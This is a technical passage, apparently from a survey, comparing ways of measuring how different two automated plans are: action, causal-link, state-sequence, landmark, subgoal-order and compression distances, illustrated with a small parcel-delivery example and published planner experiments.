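| 5 | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel at C, invoice sent | the same | 4/4 | 0 |

The average is 1/10, so the distance is 0.10. The two roads start and end at the same places, and the plans' states differ only while the van is halfway. Even then, v2 and the parcel are in the same places in both plans.

P2 is at distance 0.79 from P1. After loading, its state shares two of four facts with P1's, and during the drives the states share none. Both plans succeed, but their final states also differ, because P1 ends with v1 at the customer and v2 at the depot, while P2 ends with them the other way round.

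P4 is at distance 0.48 from P1. Both plans end in the same state, but at each of the first four steps of P4 the invoice has already gone out and the delivery is one step behind, so three of the five facts differ.

P5 is the most distant of all, at 0.80 under the full-difference rule, although it only adds a pointless drive to P1. Under the waiting rule its distance is 0.70. The drive comes first, so P5 stays one step behind P1 throughout. For example, when P1 has reached N, P5 is still at the depot with the parcel on board. The difference is 4/5 at each of the first four steps and 3/5 at the fifth. The sixth step adds 1 under the full-difference rule and 2/5 under the waiting rule.

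If v2 made the same pointless drive at the end of the plan, the first five states would match P1's, and the distance would be only 0.17 under the full-difference rule and 0.07 under the waiting rule. The position of a useless action can therefore affect the distance far more than its presence does.

The delay alone accounts for much of P5's distance. A plan that does nothing for one step and then copies P1 visits only states that P1 visits, yet its distance from P1 is 0.38 under the waiting rule and 0.54 under the full-difference rule.

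A case study by Abdelwahed and colleagues suggests that timing also matters in standard test problems. They compared two short plans for flying passengers that differ mainly in whether the plane refuels at the beginning or the end. They considered the plans nearly identical in execution, but the state-sequence distance between them was 0.44.

### Allowing for delays

One remedy is to match up the states before comparing them. Dynamic time warping, a technique well known from speech recognition, does this for two sequences that unfold at different speeds. It finds the pairing of their elements with the smallest total difference.

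*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the constraints on the pairing. It must start with the first elements of both sequences and end with the last, it must never go backwards, and it may advance by at most one element at a time in each sequence. One state can therefore have several partners, but none can go without. If D(i, j) is the smallest total for the first i states of one plan and the first j of the other, then

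D(i, j) = Δ(sᵢ, s′ⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

A program fills in a table of these totals from the start of both plans, and the last entry is the answer.

For P1 and P5, with the initial states included, the best pairing matches P1's initial state with two states of P5, the one before v2's drive and the one after it. Each later state of P1 is paired with the state of P5 that follows the same action, whether loading, one of v1's drives, or the invoice. The first pair is identical, the next five each differ by 1/2, and the last differs by 2/5, for a total of 2.9. Dividing by the six steps of the longer plan, as before, gives a distance of 0.48 instead of 0.70 or 0.80. The remaining distance comes entirely from v2, which is at N in P5 and at D in P1.

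Warping also lowers P4's distance, from 0.48 to 0.25, because the delivery no longer appears late. The remaining distance comes from the time when the customer has the invoice or the parcel but not both. P2 and P3 were already aligned with P1, so their distances stay at 0.79 and 0.10. P3 is still the closest of the four, so warping does not help when the road matters.

The result depends on details of the procedure, such as where the sequences start. If they start after the first action instead of at the initial state, P5's pointless drive has to be matched with P1's loading, which raises the total to 3.2 and the distance to 0.53. A variant called subsequence dynamic time warping removes this requirement by letting a match begin and end anywhere in the longer sequence. *STRAP* (2024) uses it to find the parts of earlier robot recordings that resemble a new one. Applied to P5, it could skip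 the first step and reduce the total from 3.2 to 2.4, but it would skip an important first step just as readily.

Another variant handles unfinished sequences. *Towards Better Human Robot Collaboration with Robust Plan Recognition and Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes a system that estimates which plan a person is following. It compares the actions seen so far with every possible opening segment of each known plan and uses the smallest distance.

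Too much freedom to stretch time can also hide differences. The plan with 100 invoices is at distance 0 from P1 under warping, since all the repeated states can pair with P1's last one. *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) mentions that different sequences can be at distance zero, and that warped distances can violate the triangle inequality, which means that two plans may be farther from each other than the sum of their distances from a third. This makes it harder to sort many plans into groups, because two plans that are both close to P1 may not be close to each other. A common safeguard is to limit how many steps apart two paired states may be. A limit of one step is enough to correct the delay in P5.

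Warping can change a conclusion if it affects some comparisons more than others. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) tested this on 12 AI models that control robots, using a measure of how similar pairs of movement sequences are. Warping raised the similarity scores by an average of 34.1% on sequences of 220 frames but only 1.2% on sequences of 7 frames, because longer movements vary more in speed. It raised every model's score by a similar amount, so the correlation between the scores and success at the robots' tasks hardly changed. The correlation ranged from 0.617 to 0.713 without warping and from 0.610 to 0.717 with it.

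The delivery plans are less uniform. Warping widens the gap between P5 and P2 from 0.09 under the waiting rule to 0.31. It would make evaluators that insert useless steps at different points look much more alike, but would have no such effect on evaluators that use different vans.

### What the problem description includes

The distance also depends on which facts make up a state, and warping does not correct for this. Leaving out the unchanging roads did not affect which plans work, but it does affect the distance, because a fact that is true in every state is one more fact that any two plans share.

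If two states share *a* facts and differ in *b*, the difference between them is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Adding *m* facts that never change reduces it to *b*/(*a* + *b* + *m*). If the description included four such facts, one for each stretch of road, P1 and P3 would share six of eight facts at the second step instead of two of four, and the distance between them would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

Katz and Sohrabi instead describe a state as a list of variables, each with one value. The invoice would be a variable whose value is either "sent" or "not sent", so its absence becomes a fact that two states can share or differ on. This change increases some distances and decreases others. The distances under the full-difference rule are as follows.

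| Facts in each state | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Four road facts added | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| "Invoice not sent" counted as a fact | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Unchanging facts don't dilute surplus steps under the full-difference rule, since each surplus step counts as 1 whatever the states contain. With 100 unchanging facts, P2's distance would be 0.04 and P5's would be 0.20, with almost all of P5's distance due to its one extra step. Under the waiting rule, P5's distance would be 0.03. It therefore makes sense to delete unchanging facts before comparing states, and to be wary of comparing distances from different problems.

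The distance also depends on how many places are on the map. If each road were a single drive from D to C, P1 and P3 would pass through identical states and their distance would be 0, even if one of the roads was flooded. With ten stops on each road, the distance would be 0.36.

In the two pairs of crate-moving plans studied by Abdelwahed and colleagues, the plans with swapped trucks were 0.21 apart by states and the reordered plans 0.19, compared with 0.75 and 0 by actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues wanted the truck swap to count as a small change, but they attribute its low score to how few of the facts in a state are about trucks, which is an example of dilution. With more trucks and fewer crates, the result could be different. The state distance also gives the swap and the reordering nearly the same score, although they considered only the reordering a real difference. This is one reason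 they proposed comparing the order in which plans reach their goals instead.

### Comparing behaviour instead of notation

The state-sequence distance is sensitive to timing and description, but it can capture a similarity that the other two distances do not. If one evaluator sends the invoice by email and another by post, their plans differ in actions and causal links but pass through the same states, so their state-sequence distance is 0.

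Nguyen and colleagues give an example of two plans that share no actions, so their action distance is 1, the maximum. The initial state contains one fact, r1, and the goal is to make r3 and r4 true. The state distance is 13/18, or 0.72, under the full-difference rule and 0.5 under the waiting rule. Both are below 1 because the plans pass through partly similar states. The choice of rule changes the state distance by 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.28 gap between the full-difference result and the action distance.

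Because this distance ignores actions, the plans do not have to be in the same format. Srivastava and colleagues give four examples: an ordinary sequence of actions, a contingent plan with branches for different circumstances, a hierarchical plan that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and a policy, which specifies what to do in each state instead of listing steps. A list of actions and a policy have few parts to match directly, but if both send v1 through N with the parcel on board, their states will have this in common. Users may also care about the states themselves, for example if v2 must stay at the depot in case of an emergency.

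Comparing plans by their states requires running them in a simulator, which Srivastava and colleagues list as the main drawback of this approach. If a plan is invalid, the simulator can't record any states after the first impossible action, whereas the action-set distance can still use the whole list of actions. Branching plans and policies may pass through different states on each run, depending on chance or circumstances. The formula accepts only one state sequence per plan, so a comparison has to fix the circumstances or average over many runs.

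Comparing hierarchical plans also requires an agreed step size. If the simulator records a state only when the whole delivery is complete, four of P1's steps become one, so the same behaviour produces a shorter sequence and the two plans no longer match.

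## Where the three distances disagree

The table below gives all three distances from P1. Every satisfied precondition counts as a causal link, and the full-difference rule applies to surplus steps.

| Plan | Change from P1 | Actions | Causal links | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | other van | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| P3 | other road | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| P4 | invoice sent first | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
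| P5 | unnecessary drive at the start | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Ranked from most to least different from P1, the plans are in the order P2, P3, P5, P4 by both action distance and causal-link distance, but P5, P2, P4, P3 by state-sequence distance. The evaluator who wrote P4 therefore came closest to P1 by the first two measures, and the evaluator who wrote P3 came closest by the third.

Part of this reversal is fragile. The state distances of P5 and P2 differ by only 0.01, and the waiting rule lowers P5's to 0.70, below P2's. P3's position is more robust: it is the closest to P1 by states under either rule, and also with time warping, but it is farther from P1 than P4 and P5 are by actions and links. P3 keeps to P1's timetable while P4 and P5 run one step late, and the delay affects only the state distance.

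The action and link distances are within 0.06 of each other for all four plans, but computing both may still be useful because they can differ more for other plans. The gap between them is usually smaller than the gap between either one and the state distance. In a small example by Nguyen and colleagues, two plans that share two of their three actions are 0.50 apart by actions and 0.57 apart by links, because the action that differs also has its own links.

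### Three plans, two groupings

The three distances disagree most sharply in the three-goal example of Srivastava and colleagues. The table labels the example's plans parallel, sequential and dependent. In the dependent plan, each later action requires the previous goal.

| Pair of plans | Actions | Causal links | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| parallel and sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| sequential and dependent | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 |
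| parallel and dependent | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The sequential plan matches the parallel plan in its actions and causal links, but it matches the dependent plan in its state sequence, whichever rule applies to surplus steps. Both groupings are defensible because the sequential and dependent plans look identical until an action fails.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that comparing actions by position gives a third answer, in which all three plans are different. They list six possible distances, comparing actions, states or links either as sets or by how the plans begin. Their experiments used only the three set-based distances.

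### Enforcing one distance and measuring the others

Constructed examples prove that the distances can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens on ordinary problems. Srivastava and colleagues investigated this on six logistics problems using GP-CSP, the planner that turns a problem into variables and constraints.

As in the LPG-d tests, each setting specified a number of plans, k, and a minimum distance, d. The researchers varied d from 0.01 to 0.95 and raised k from 2 until GP-CSP could find no more plans within 30 steps. The planner looked for one plan at a time and required each new plan to be far enough from all the earlier ones. Searching for all k plans at once solved fewer problems. The researchers ran the experiment separately for each of the three distances.

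GP-CSP solved 237 settings when it had to keep the plans apart by actions, 462 by states and 565 by links. Srivastava and colleagues explain that plans with different actions will probably also have different states and links, so meeting the action requirement tends to meet the others. Consistent with this, GP-CSP solved 216 of those 237 settings under each of the other two requirements as well. Among the 216, the action requirement was the fastest to satisfy in 84, the state requirement in 70 and the link requirement in 62. The action requirement was therefore the hardest to meet but often the quickest when GP-CSP could meet it, perhaps because a tight constraint rules out unpromising plans early.

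The causal-link distance's overall lead over the state-sequence distance depends on the easiest problem. With d at 0.1, GP-CSP found ten plans for that problem using links and three using states. On each of the other five problems, it found at least as many using states as using links. Across the 14 values of d the paper lists results for, links lead on the easiest problem by 115 settings to 18, while states lead on the other five by 240 to 200.

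A threshold of 0.1 is also easier to meet on the link scale than on the other two. As a baseline, the researchers let GP-CSP choose values at random, with no distance requirement, and averaged the distance between the two closest plans in each set. On the six problems, this average ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 by actions, 0.04 to 0.15 by states and 0.14 to 0.46 by links. On every problem, the link figure was two to four times the action figure. Plans were therefore much farther apart by links even without a distance requirement, which helps to explain why GP-CSP met so many of the link requirements.

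### Reading the cross-table

The researchers also took the plans GP-CSP had found with one distance and measured them with the other two. In the table below, the row gives the distance the planner had to enforce and the column gives the distance measured afterwards. Each entry is the average ratio of the measured distance to the enforced one.

| Distance enforced | Actions | States | Causal links |
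|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| States | 0.49 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Causal links | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1 |

For example, plans GP-CSP had kept 0.20 apart by actions would typically be about 0.25 apart by states and 0.40 by links, but plans it had kept 0.20 apart by states would be only about 0.10 apart by actions. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that enforcing the action distance usually also produces variety by the other two measures, and that the converse is less likely.

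The ratio between two distances is not constant. If it were, the 1.26 in the top row would imply 0.79 for the reverse comparison, but the table has 0.49. One reason is that each row covers different settings. Another may be that the planner meets a requirement in the easiest way. Reordering a plan increases its state distance without changing its actions, so a planner required to vary the states has little need to change the actions. The table is consistent with this explanation, since for all three pairs of distances, each distance is larger relative to the other when the planner has to enforce it.

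The 1.99 ratio of link to action distances describes plans that are fairly close together. GP-CSP failed to find even two plans at least 0.5 apart by actions on five of the six problems. Link distances cannot be twice as large as action distances above 0.5, because no distance can exceed 1.

The choice of divisor also matters for such plans. For actions, Srivastava and colleagues divide by the sum of the two plans' lengths, which roughly halves the distance between similar plans. They do not give a divisor for links. If they used the sum of the lengths only for actions, this could explain much of the apparent doubling and some of the difficulty of reaching a given action distance. Nguyen and colleagues print the same table but give the more common formula for both actions and links, so it is unclear from the papers which divisors were used for the table.

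The 1.26 for states is partly due to differences in plan length, since state distances were the smallest of the three when all the plans in a set had about the same number of steps.

All these figures are averages from one planner on one kind of problem, and a single pair of plans can differ widely from them. P3's state distance from P1 is 0.18 times its action distance, whereas P5's is 4.8 times its action distance. The experiment suggests that a planner told to vary the actions in logistics plans will usually vary the states and links too. It cannot show which distance best captures a difference of strategy, because nobody judged whether the plans were based on different ideas.

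Abdelwahed and colleagues later left causal-link distance out of their own comparison on the grounds that the 2007 experiment had found action distance to produce more diverse plans. That experiment measured diversity by how far apart the plans were on these same three distances, so its result is a weak reason to discard one of them.

### Crates, trucks and two kinds of error

Unlike the logistics experiment, the crate-moving plans that Abdelwahed and colleagues examined come with a human opinion about which plans are really different. The truck swap is a larger change than the reordering by both the action distance (0.75 against 0) and the state distance (0.21 against 0.19), but the researchers considered only the reordering a real difference. Two distances can therefore agree without either matching a person's judgement.

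The state scores are nearly equal for different reasons. The reordered plans have the same first nine steps and end in the same state, so their states differ only after steps 10 to 14, by an average of nearly 0.6. With the trucks swapped, the states differ after every step except the first, but by an average of only a little over 0.2. Averaged over all 15 steps, a large difference for a third of the plan is almost the same as a small difference for nearly all of it. Plotting the difference at each step would distinguish the two cases.

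### Ranking planners by several measures

The choice of distance can also change which planner appears to produce the most varied plans. Katz and Sohrabi used a single scoring program, *diversescore*, to compare six planners on 1,276 problems.

They scored plans by actions, by states and by uniqueness, a cruder measure that Roberts and colleagues had introduced, but not by causal links. Uniqueness gives a pair of plans 0 if all the actions in one also appear in the other, and 1 otherwise. P2 and P3 therefore each score 1 against P1, while the reordered P4 and the padded P5 score 0.

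Katz and Sohrabi had each planner find five plans for each problem. A planner's score on a problem was the average distance between its plans, or 0 if it found fewer than five, and its total was the sum of its scores over all the problems. These totals put the planners in the same order under all three measures, which is also their order by number of problems solved. A planner that solves ten times as many problems will have a higher total on almost any measure, so this agreement doesn't show that the choice of measure is unimportant.

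Dividing each total by the number of problems solved removes this effect.

| Planner | Problems solved | Actions | States | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLAMA | 178 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Katz and Sohrabi's planner | 1,143 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| RWS | 51 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| MQA | 615 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ITA | 611 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| DIV | 95 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The same two planners rank in the top two by every measure. DIV ranks last by action distance but fourth by state distance, ahead of MQA and ITA. RWS, which chooses its actions at random, ranks third by action and state distance but fifth by uniqueness.

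DIV is the only one of the six whose plans are farther apart by states than by actions, which seems odd because its designers built it to keep plans apart by their actions. Its uniqueness score suggests why. In about 44% of the pairs, one plan's actions all appear in the other, as in P1 and P4 or P1 and P5. Such reordering and padding barely affect the action distance but can greatly increase the state distance. Roberts and colleagues saw something similar with their own version of DIV. On crate-moving problems it returned 1,848 plans, but only 54 remained after they removed reorderings and padded copies.

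Each planner's average covers only the problems it solved, which weakens comparisons between planners. The 95 problems DIV solved may be easier or harder to solve in varied ways than the 1,143 solved by Katz and Sohrabi's planner. That planner could also collect up to 1,000 plans per problem, from which the scoring program picked five to suit each measure, so its action and state scores may describe different sets of plans.

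The winner changes when the planners have to find ten plans instead of five. RWS then comes first by action distance, with 0.69 against 0.67 for DLAMA, and DLAMA comes first by state distance, with 0.54 against 0.51. The margins are small and RWS solved only 31 problems, so these results are weak evidence of which planner is better. But a researcher could truthfully report either planner as the winner by choosing which distance to use.

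Katz and Sohrabi also averaged the measures in various combinations. They argue that combining states and uniqueness makes up for some of the main weaknesses of comparing actions. An average is convenient for a competition between planners, but it can hide disagreements between the measures that a reader needs to know about. For the delivery plans, the mean of the action and state distances gives the order P2, P5, P3, P4, which matches neither the action ranking nor the state ranking. P3 scores 0.34 and P4 scores 0.24, but a reader can't tell from these scores that P3 uses a different road at the same times, while P4 uses the same road and bills the customer first.

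## Distances designed to ignore inessential differences

Padding (as in P5), the order of independent steps (P4) and resource swaps (P2) can all increase the distance between two plans even when their approach is the same. A firm that cares only about the choice of road would want a measure that puts P2, P4 and P5 at distance 0 from P1, and P3 farther away. Some researchers have designed new measures for this, while others simplify the plans first or treat some of them as equivalent.

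### Duplicates and wasted steps

Uniqueness, the all-or-nothing measure of Roberts and colleagues, ignores reordering and the simplest kind of padding, so P4 and P5 both score 0 against P1. But two plans with different padding, such as P5 and a variant in which v2 drives to S instead of N, still count as unique.

To detect such cases, Roberts and colleagues also measured parsimony, which is the length of a minimal plan contained in the original plan divided by the length of the original. They searched for the minimal plan using only the original plan's actions, stopping each search after two hours if it hadn't finished. P1 to P4 have a parsimony of 1, P5 has 5/6, and the plan that sends the invoice 100 times has 5/104, or about 0.05.

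The two measures gave very different impressions of the same planners on the crate-moving problems, known as Depot.

| Planner | Plans found | Unique plans | Mean parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIV | 1,848 | 54 (2.9%) | 0.93 |
| ITA | 2,263 | 246 (10.9%) | 1.00 |
| RWS | 4,517 | 3,181 (70.4%) | 0.74 |
| LPG-d | 18,038 | 17,991 (99.7%) | 0.53 |

DIV's plans were mostly concise but repeated one another. LPG-d's plans were almost all unique, but their median parsimony was 0.44, so at least half of the plans that Roberts and colleagues could measure would have worked with fewer than half their steps. Uniqueness does not always come from padding, though. On planetary rover problems, LPG-d's plans were all unique and had a mean parsimony of 0.95.

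These results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that LPG-d's plans were farther apart than those from unmodified LPG. Roberts and colleagues suspect that unmodified LPG scored lower because its plans contained fewer unnecessary actions.

A planner can also use parsimony to guide its search. MQA, another planner by Roberts and colleagues, keeps several ranked lists of partial plans and extends a plan from each in turn. One version ranked the plans in one list only by their distance from earlier plans. It returned 6,498 Depot plans, of which only 8 were unique, with a mean parsimony of 0.71. Another version ranked that list first by how close each partial plan seemed to the goal, which favors short plans, and then by distance. It returned 2,688 plans, of which 699 were unique, with a mean parsimony of 0.96.

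Neither measure helps with resource swaps. P2 has no wasted steps and scores 1 for uniqueness against P1.

### Comparing landmarks

Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, proposed comparing plans only by how they achieve landmarks. A landmark is a fact, or a choice among several facts, that every plan for a problem must make true at some point. Having the parcel at C is a landmark of the delivery problem, but it doesn't help compare plans because they all satisfy it in the same way. An either-or landmark, such as the parcel being in v1 or v2, is more useful because plans can differ in which fact they make true.

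For each either-or landmark φ, let φ(p) be the set of options that plan p makes true. If there are n such landmarks, the distance between plans p and q is

(1/n) × Σ |φ(p) △ φ(q)| / |φ(p) ∪ φ(q)|

The sum runs over the n landmarks, and △ stands for the options that only one of the two plans makes true. This is the same as applying the action-set distance formula to each landmark and averaging the results.

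Bryce illustrates landmark distance with three small road networks. In the first, a traveller goes from place 0 to place 2 through one of four intermediate places, each with a dead end attached. If one plan goes through place 1a and another takes the same route but drives into the dead end and back, their landmark distance is 0, because the dead end is not an option in any landmark. Their action distance is 2/4, because they share two of four distinct actions. Bryce's table prints 2/6, which does not match the formula in the paper. A plan through place 1b is at distance 1 from both plans by either measure.

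In the second network, the traveller can make each move with any of four trucks. Changing the truck gives an action distance of 1 but a landmark distance of 0. The trucks appear only in the names of the actions, not in their preconditions or effects, so they are not part of any state and cannot be part of a landmark.

The measure can miss differences between plans, as it does in the third network, where the traveller can reach 1a through either of two smaller places and 1b through either of two others. Every plan must pass through one of these four places, so together they form a landmark, but LAMA, the planner Bryce used to find landmarks, does not detect it. Two plans that reach 1a by different roads are therefore at distance 0.

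The delivery problem has three either-or landmarks. The table lists the options that each plan makes true.

| Either-or landmark | P1 and P4 | P2 | P3 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which van holds the parcel | v1 | v2 | v1 | v1 |
| Which van is at N or S | v1 at N | v2 at N | v1 at S | v1 at N, v2 at N |
| Which van is at C | v1 | v2 | v1 | v1 |
| **Distance from P1** | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The van swap gets the maximum distance of 1 because the vans, unlike Bryce's trucks, appear in the facts. A plan that sends v2 through S also gets a distance of 1, so the choice of road again doesn't affect the distance once the van is different.

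Padding can still raise the distance too, because v2's pointless drive in P5 takes it to N, which is an option in one of the landmarks. If v2 continued to C, P5 would be at distance 1/3 from P1, as far away as the plan that uses the other road. P5 is also a counterexample to Bryce's claim that any distance above 0 guarantees a different causal proof (a different account of how the actions achieve the goal), because P1 and P5 have the same causal links on chains that lead to the goal.

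The result for P3 depends on finding the landmark about N and S. Without it, P3 and P5 would both be at distance 0 from P1. LAMA missed the landmark in the same position in the third network.

Bryce also built a planner, DLAMA, that selects one option from each either-or landmark, favouring options it has not selected for earlier plans. It then uses LAMA to find a plan that makes the selected options true. Bryce compared sets of four plans from DLAMA with sets from LPG-d and from FFGrDiv, another planner that looks for unshared actions. On larger versions of the network with dead ends, LPG-d increased the action distance between its plans by adding trips into the dead ends and back. DLAMA reached the maximum on both distances and found the shortest plans.

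On the artificial networks and five standard kinds of problem, sets of plans with a high landmark distance also had a high action distance, but many sets with a high action distance had a low landmark distance. Padding and swaps probably explain some of that gap, but Bryce notes that many standard problems also offer real alternatives that no landmark covers.

High landmark distance went with high action distance in these experiments, but it does not have to. Suppose the delivery firm owned only v1 and every plan included the same ten office tasks. The only either-or landmark would be whether v1 goes to N or S, so P1 and P3 would have a landmark distance of 1 but an action distance of only 4/17, or about 0.24.

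### Comparing when plans reach their goals

The subgoal-order measure of Abdelwahed and colleagues compares plans only by which goals they achieve and at which steps. A program runs each plan and writes a string with one letter for each step. In the delivery problem, A could stand for delivering the parcel, B for sending the invoice and X for a step that achieves neither. The distance between two plans is the number of positions at which their strings differ, divided by the length of the longer string.

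P1, P2 and P3 all become XXXAB, so P2 and P3 are at distance 0 from P1. P4 becomes BXXXA, which differs from XXXAB at three of five positions, so its distance from P1 is 3/5. The measure ignores the van swap, but it also ignores the choice of road, and it assigns a large distance to the early invoice. P5 becomes XXXXAB. If the extra position counts as a difference, its distance from P1 is 1/2, because one wasted step at the start delays both goals.

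Abdelwahed and colleagues also proposed a partial-order measure, which compares groups of dependent actions. The distance is the share of groups that occur in only one of the plans, and it was 0.86 for the plans with swapped trucks. A true partial order records only which actions must come before which others, so moving an independent step should not affect it.

In practice, the groups did depend on the order of the actions. In a planetary rover example, two plans contained the same ten actions, but one action came fifth in the first plan and last in the second. The program grouped this action with the one just before it in each plan, which changed other groups too. The plans shared only 4 of 9 distinct groups, a distance of 0.56.

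Abdelwahed and colleagues tested both measures on four pairs of plans and gave their own opinion of how similar the plans in each pair were. The table shows their reported similarities converted to distances.

| Pair of plans | Researchers' opinion | Subgoal order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates moved by a different truck | identical | 0 | 0.86 |
| Crates put in place in a different order | different | 0.33 | 0.29 |
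| Satellite takes two images in the opposite order | similar | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Plane refuels at the start or at the end | almost identical | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The partial-order measure gives its lowest distance to the only pair the researchers considered different. They concede that the measure did not perform as expected and suggest that the method for extracting the groups may be partly responsible.

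The researchers are more optimistic about subgoal order, which is justified for the two crate pairs. But the refuelling plans, which they considered almost identical, get the same 0.33 as the reordered crate plans. One reason is that the refuelling plans are short, so moving one step affects a large share of the positions. The researchers' opinions are also hard to reconcile. The satellite plans and the reordered crate plans both reach their goals in a different order, yet the researchers called one pair similar and the other different. The comparison uses only four pairs, chosen to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so it cannot show how well either measure matches human judgement in general.

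### Compression distance

Goldman and Kuter wanted a measure with a firmer theoretical basis. They define the difference between two plans by how surprising one is to someone who already has the other. Their starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as input. If y helps a lot, K(x|y) is small. The ideal distance, which *Clustering by compression* sets out, is

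max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

No program can calculate K for every text, so in practice one uses the size of a compressed file instead. Apart from a small error term, the top of the fraction equals K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}, where xy is the two texts joined together, as *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) shows. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, this gives the normalized compression distance:

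[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

For example, suppose two plans compress to 60 bytes each and the joined text compresses to 75 bytes. The second plan adds 15 bytes to the first, so the distance is 15/60, or 0.25.

Goldman and Kuter compared this distance with earlier measures and found both strengths and weaknesses. They also used it to choose varied training examples for a program that learns to break large tasks into smaller ones. The method needs no information about preconditions, effects or goals, and can pick up patterns that a comparison of whole actions misses. For instance, "load v1" and "load v2" are completely different as actions but nearly the same as text.

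The drawback is that the choice of road looks just as minor. A short program can turn P1 into P2 by replacing v1 with v2, and an equally short program can turn P1 into P3 by replacing N with S, so even a perfect compressor would put P2 and P3 at about the same distance from P1. According to *Clustering by compression*, the ideal distance is small whenever two files are similar in any of a wide range of respects. This helps to find hidden resemblances, but not to separate differences that matter from those that don't.

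Real compressors cause further problems. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* compared files of historical records and unexpectedly found that two identical files did not have a distance of 0. In experiments reported in *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words*, the common compressors gzip and bzip2 sometimes gave distances above 1, but another compressor, PPMZ, never did.

*Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* expects better compression to give better results, but *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* warns that it may not improve the distance. These errors are likely to matter most for short plans, like those in the delivery problem, because they give a compressor little text to work with.

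### Simplifying plans before measuring them

Another option is to remove inessential differences from the plans and then apply an ordinary distance. In the delivery problem, this means deleting useless steps, ignoring the order of independent steps and treating the two vans as interchangeable.

**Deleting useless steps.** Removing all redundancy is hard in general, but a conventional program can quickly check whether a plan would still work without a particular action or pair of consecutive actions. *ACPBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models reason about plans, includes questions of both kinds. The single-action check finds v2's pointless drive in P5. If v1 makes a detour to S and back before going to N, removing either drive alone breaks the plan, but the pair check finds the detour. If the evaluator sends the invoice while v1 is at S, the two drives are no longer consecutive, and neither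 check finds them.

Action Elimination can handle this case. It goes through the plan from the start and tries removing each action, along with any later actions that the removal makes impossible. If the goal still holds at the end, the removal is permanent. Removing v1's drive to S makes the drive back impossible, so both are removed, and the rest of the plan still works. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes Action Elimination as a reinvention of an earlier method called greedy justification, and lists it among several efficient methods that can find redundant actions but may not find them all.

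Deleting steps can also create a difference. Suppose two evaluators both send the invoice by email and by post, but in opposite orders. The action distance between their plans is 0. Action Elimination removes whichever step comes first, which leaves one plan with the letter and the other with the email, and the distance rises to 1/3. To avoid this, one could always prefer the same delivery method, or compare all the minimal versions of each plan and take the smallest distance.

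In *Summarizing and Comparing Story Plans* (2016), Amos-Binks, Roberts and Young simplify plans more drastically. They want to compare plans for branching stories by the events that readers would remember. Earlier research on folk tales found that people tend to recall events that have many causal connections or are on the story's main causal chain. Amos-Binks and colleagues therefore score each step by counting how many of its preconditions earlier steps satisfy and how many of its effects later steps use, and base a summary partly on these scores.

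In P1, loading and unloading score 3, each drive scores 2 and the invoice scores 1. The steps people remember from a story are not necessarily the ones that matter in a delivery. A summary that kept only the highest-scoring steps would leave out the road, so P1 and P3 would look identical.

Comparing plans as sets of actions ignores the order of those actions. Planners can also avoid generating reorderings. Top-quality planning means finding every plan up to a given cost, and *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) describes several versions that leave out some of these plans. One version needs only one plan from each group with the same actions. Another can leave out a plan if the results already include one that uses only some of its actions. Together, these rules reduce the infinitely many delivery plans to four, one for each combination of van and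 road.

A third version excludes any plan that passes through the same state twice. It removes plans with v1's detour to S and back or with repeated invoices, but it keeps P5, because v2 never returns to the depot and so no state recurs. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi show that all three versions follow from one general definition that lets the user specify any rule for when one plan makes another unnecessary.

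Order sometimes matters even when the problem description allows any order. Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Some Orders Are Important*, note that the description may be missing a precondition or a user's preference. They let the user list the actions whose relative order matters. Two plans are then equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times and the listed actions come in the same order. P1 and P4 are not equivalent if the firm lists unloading and invoicing, but they are if it lists nothing.

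Katz and colleagues tried this on standard test problems, choosing the important actions by hand for each kind of problem. In 109 of the 325 problems where the comparison was possible, preserving the chosen orders gave as many plans as ignoring order completely. In the most extreme case, about 4 million lowest-cost plans were reduced to 8.

The result depends on which actions are listed. For the crate-moving problems, Katz and colleagues listed loading and unloading. The two reordered crate plans from Abdelwahed and colleagues load and unload the crates in the same order, so this list would make them equivalent. Adding the action that drops a crate in its final place would make them different, as Abdelwahed and colleagues wanted.

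One way to treat the vans as interchangeable is to rename them in order of first use, so that the first van used in any plan becomes "van A". This makes P2 identical to P1. Unlike removing the names, renaming still shows how many vans a plan uses.

Useless steps have to be removed before the vans are renamed, however. Otherwise, v2 would become van A in P5 because it moves first, and v1, which makes the delivery, would become van B. The action distance between P1 and P5 would then rise from 0.17 to 0.78. Reordering steps can cause a similar problem when two vans carry different parcels, because the order of loading determines which van gets which name. A safer method is to try every way of matching the vans in one plan with those in the other and keep the smallest distance. The number of possible matchings grows quickly, from two for two vans to more than 3.6 million for ten.

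After all three simplifications, only P3 differs from P1.

| Distance from P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
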